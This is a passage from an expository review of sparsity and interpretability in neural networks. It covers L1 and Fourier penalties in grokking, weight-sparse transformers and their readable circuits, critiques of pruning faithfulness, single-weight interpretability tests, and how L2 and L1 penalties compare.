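L1 penalties can produce grokking on other tasks. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found that an L1 penalty induces grokking when the correct solution is sparse, and a nuclear-norm penalty does so when it is low-rank. Deep linear networks generalised without any explicit penalty when the data had sparse or low-rank structure.

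### An L1 penalty on frequencies

If the choice of axes is the problem, an L1 penalty on wave strengths should work better. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani applied such a penalty to the embedding and unembedding layers. Their networks trained up to three times faster and generalised without the long delay.

They also trained networks on several operations at once. Addition and subtraction used the same frequencies, but multiplication needs different waves from addition because it behaves like addition only after the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2 by 6 means multiplying 3² by 3³, so the exponents add to give 3⁵, which is 5. The waves for multiplication follow this order of powers instead of numerical order.

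Networks trained on both operations mixed the two sets of waves in the same embedding dimensions, which made it harder to intervene on one operation alone. The sets separated when Dalal and colleagues applied the Fourier penalty to groups of dimensions, so the penalty can make an embedding more modular as well as sparser.

A sparsity penalty therefore seems to help when its axes match those of the algorithm, but someone has to know the algorithm before training. Weight decay doesn't require this knowledge, and the networks Nanda and colleagues trained with it still ended up using a few frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found similarly sparse Fourier embeddings in a transformer and two kinds of MLP, using the best regularisation strength for each, but it analysed only one seed per network.

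### Holding most weights at zero

For ordinary text or code, nobody knows in advance which axes would suit the algorithm. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers on Python code and limited the number of connections directly. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually lowered the share they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

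A weight set to zero still receives gradients, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. Gao and colleagues also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network. They trained the sparse models with both enforced zeros and ordinary weight decay (λ = 0.1).

Enforced zeros give even the residual stream natural axes. Rotating the stream would turn many zeros into non-zero weights and exceed the limit on non-zero weights, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. The limit therefore favors storing a concept in a few particular channels.

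To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node an adjustable number that determined whether the node stayed in the circuit. They fixed the activation of each deleted node at its average over the training text. An optimiser then adjusted these numbers, leaving the weights unchanged, to lower the task loss while keeping few nodes. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

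Averaged over the 20 tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models. They were also necessary, since deleting only their few nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

### How one circuit closes a string

The small string-closing circuit from the beginning shows how readable the result can be. The first MLP layer writes two values at the opening quotation mark. The first value is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind it is.

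About nine layers later, an attention head uses the detector value as its key. The last token therefore attends to the opening quotation mark, and the head copies the recorded type of quotation mark to the last position. A positive copied value favours a closing double quotation mark, and a negative one favours a single quotation mark. The two neurons and two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

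A second circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. Among 10 tokens, one opening bracket would give an average of 0.1 and two would give 0.2, but two among 50 tokens would give only 0.04. Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that the network would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying a sparse model can sometimes show how an ordinary one works.

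The bracket circuit is harder to isolate, however. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Much of this overhead arises because hardware is built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

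### Readable circuits that the network may not use

A small circuit explains a network only if it is faithful, meaning that it reaches its answers in the same way as the full network. In the online post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) questions whether the circuits in weight-sparse models are faithful. He trained sparse and dense transformers on simple stories and partly reproduced the original result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower.

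Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the network had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The network would not have learned this pattern from stories, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the task with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. Searching a large network for nodes to delete can therefore create a behaviour that the network did not have.

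Even on a real task, a pruned circuit can work differently from the full network. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full network the same head attended strongly to the name. Other nodes changed meaning after pruning, including one that distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned network.

The clearest test uses sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only matching the first name also works when both names have the same gender, and the full network got 81% of those prompts right. Drori pruned the network 100 times from different starting points, and 77 of the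 circuits reached the target loss. Many of these gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun on same-gender prompts, so pruning had replaced the network's method with the wrong rule.

This is strong evidence against Drori's version of the pruning method, but it is less certain to apply to the original circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. He suspects that using averages would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. He also stresses that his results concern pruning and do not show that sparse training is a mistake.

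Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they had already conceded in their paper that the circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs. They argue that fixing nodes at their averages is more likely to understate a network's interpretability than to overstate it. Drori's circuits show that pruning can also overstate it, at least when it sets nodes to zero.

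A commenter on the post suggests that pruning may select nodes whose deletions happen to cancel out. The proposed remedy is to delete random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the supposedly unused nodes and accept a circuit only if it keeps working. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar problem outside sparse transformers, where a variant of the transcoder can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations.

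### Testing weights one at a time

In the preprint *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse training without extracting circuits. They set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed in a large sample of text. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

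They tested each rule by removing the weight and then restoring it only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.004, restoring it at those positions must bring the loss back to 3.001 or below, a recovery of at least 75%. Restoring it only at the other positions must recover at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applies would explain nothing.

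| Network | Rule works on the text it came from | Rule works reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37% | 15% |
| Drori, sparse | 21% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12% | 0.4% |

All figures refer to non-zero weights. Drori's two networks give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a dataset. The sparse one has about six times as many reliably explained weights. This result supports sparse training without relying on the disputed pruning method.

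It also leaves at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse network without a reliable rule. The preprint's abstract says 12% to 31% of weights are interpretable, which is more than the strictest test supports. In the sparse networks, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss pass the test. A rule explains when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation.

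### What an L2 penalty leaves undone

An L2 penalty pushes towards small weights, which often means many connections instead of few. Suppose 100 channels carry the same signal, and a neuron must receive it with a total strength of 1. It can read one channel with a weight of 1 or all 100 with a weight of 0.01 each.

| Penalty | One connection | 100 connections |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (sum of squares) | 1 | 0.01 |
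| L1 (sum of absolute values) | 1 | 1 |
| Number of non-zero weights | 1 | 100 |

The L2 penalty is a hundred times lower for the spread-out version, which fits Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that weight decay encourages a network to spread its computation. The L1 penalty is the same for both versions, and only a limit on the number of non-zero weights favours the single connection. An L2 penalty can remove whole directions from a product of matrices, but each remaining direction may still connect every input to every output.

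In the preprint *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters for circuits. They approximated a weight matrix from trained language models as the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between the two reads from and writes to only a few places. For the same effect on a task, their circuits had fewer active connections than those from two methods that train a replacement for the original matrix. Exact factorisations with dense factors, used as a control, did not account for the advantage. So dividing a matrix into separate directions, as singular value decomposition does, is not enough to give a circuit few connections.

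Their method also avoids training a sparse model from the start, but it describes an approximation of the original matrix. Parts of ordinary models may need less rewriting than this. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders. Weight decay may contribute to this sparsity, along with the neurons' activation function, but testing that would require a comparison with models trained without weight decay.
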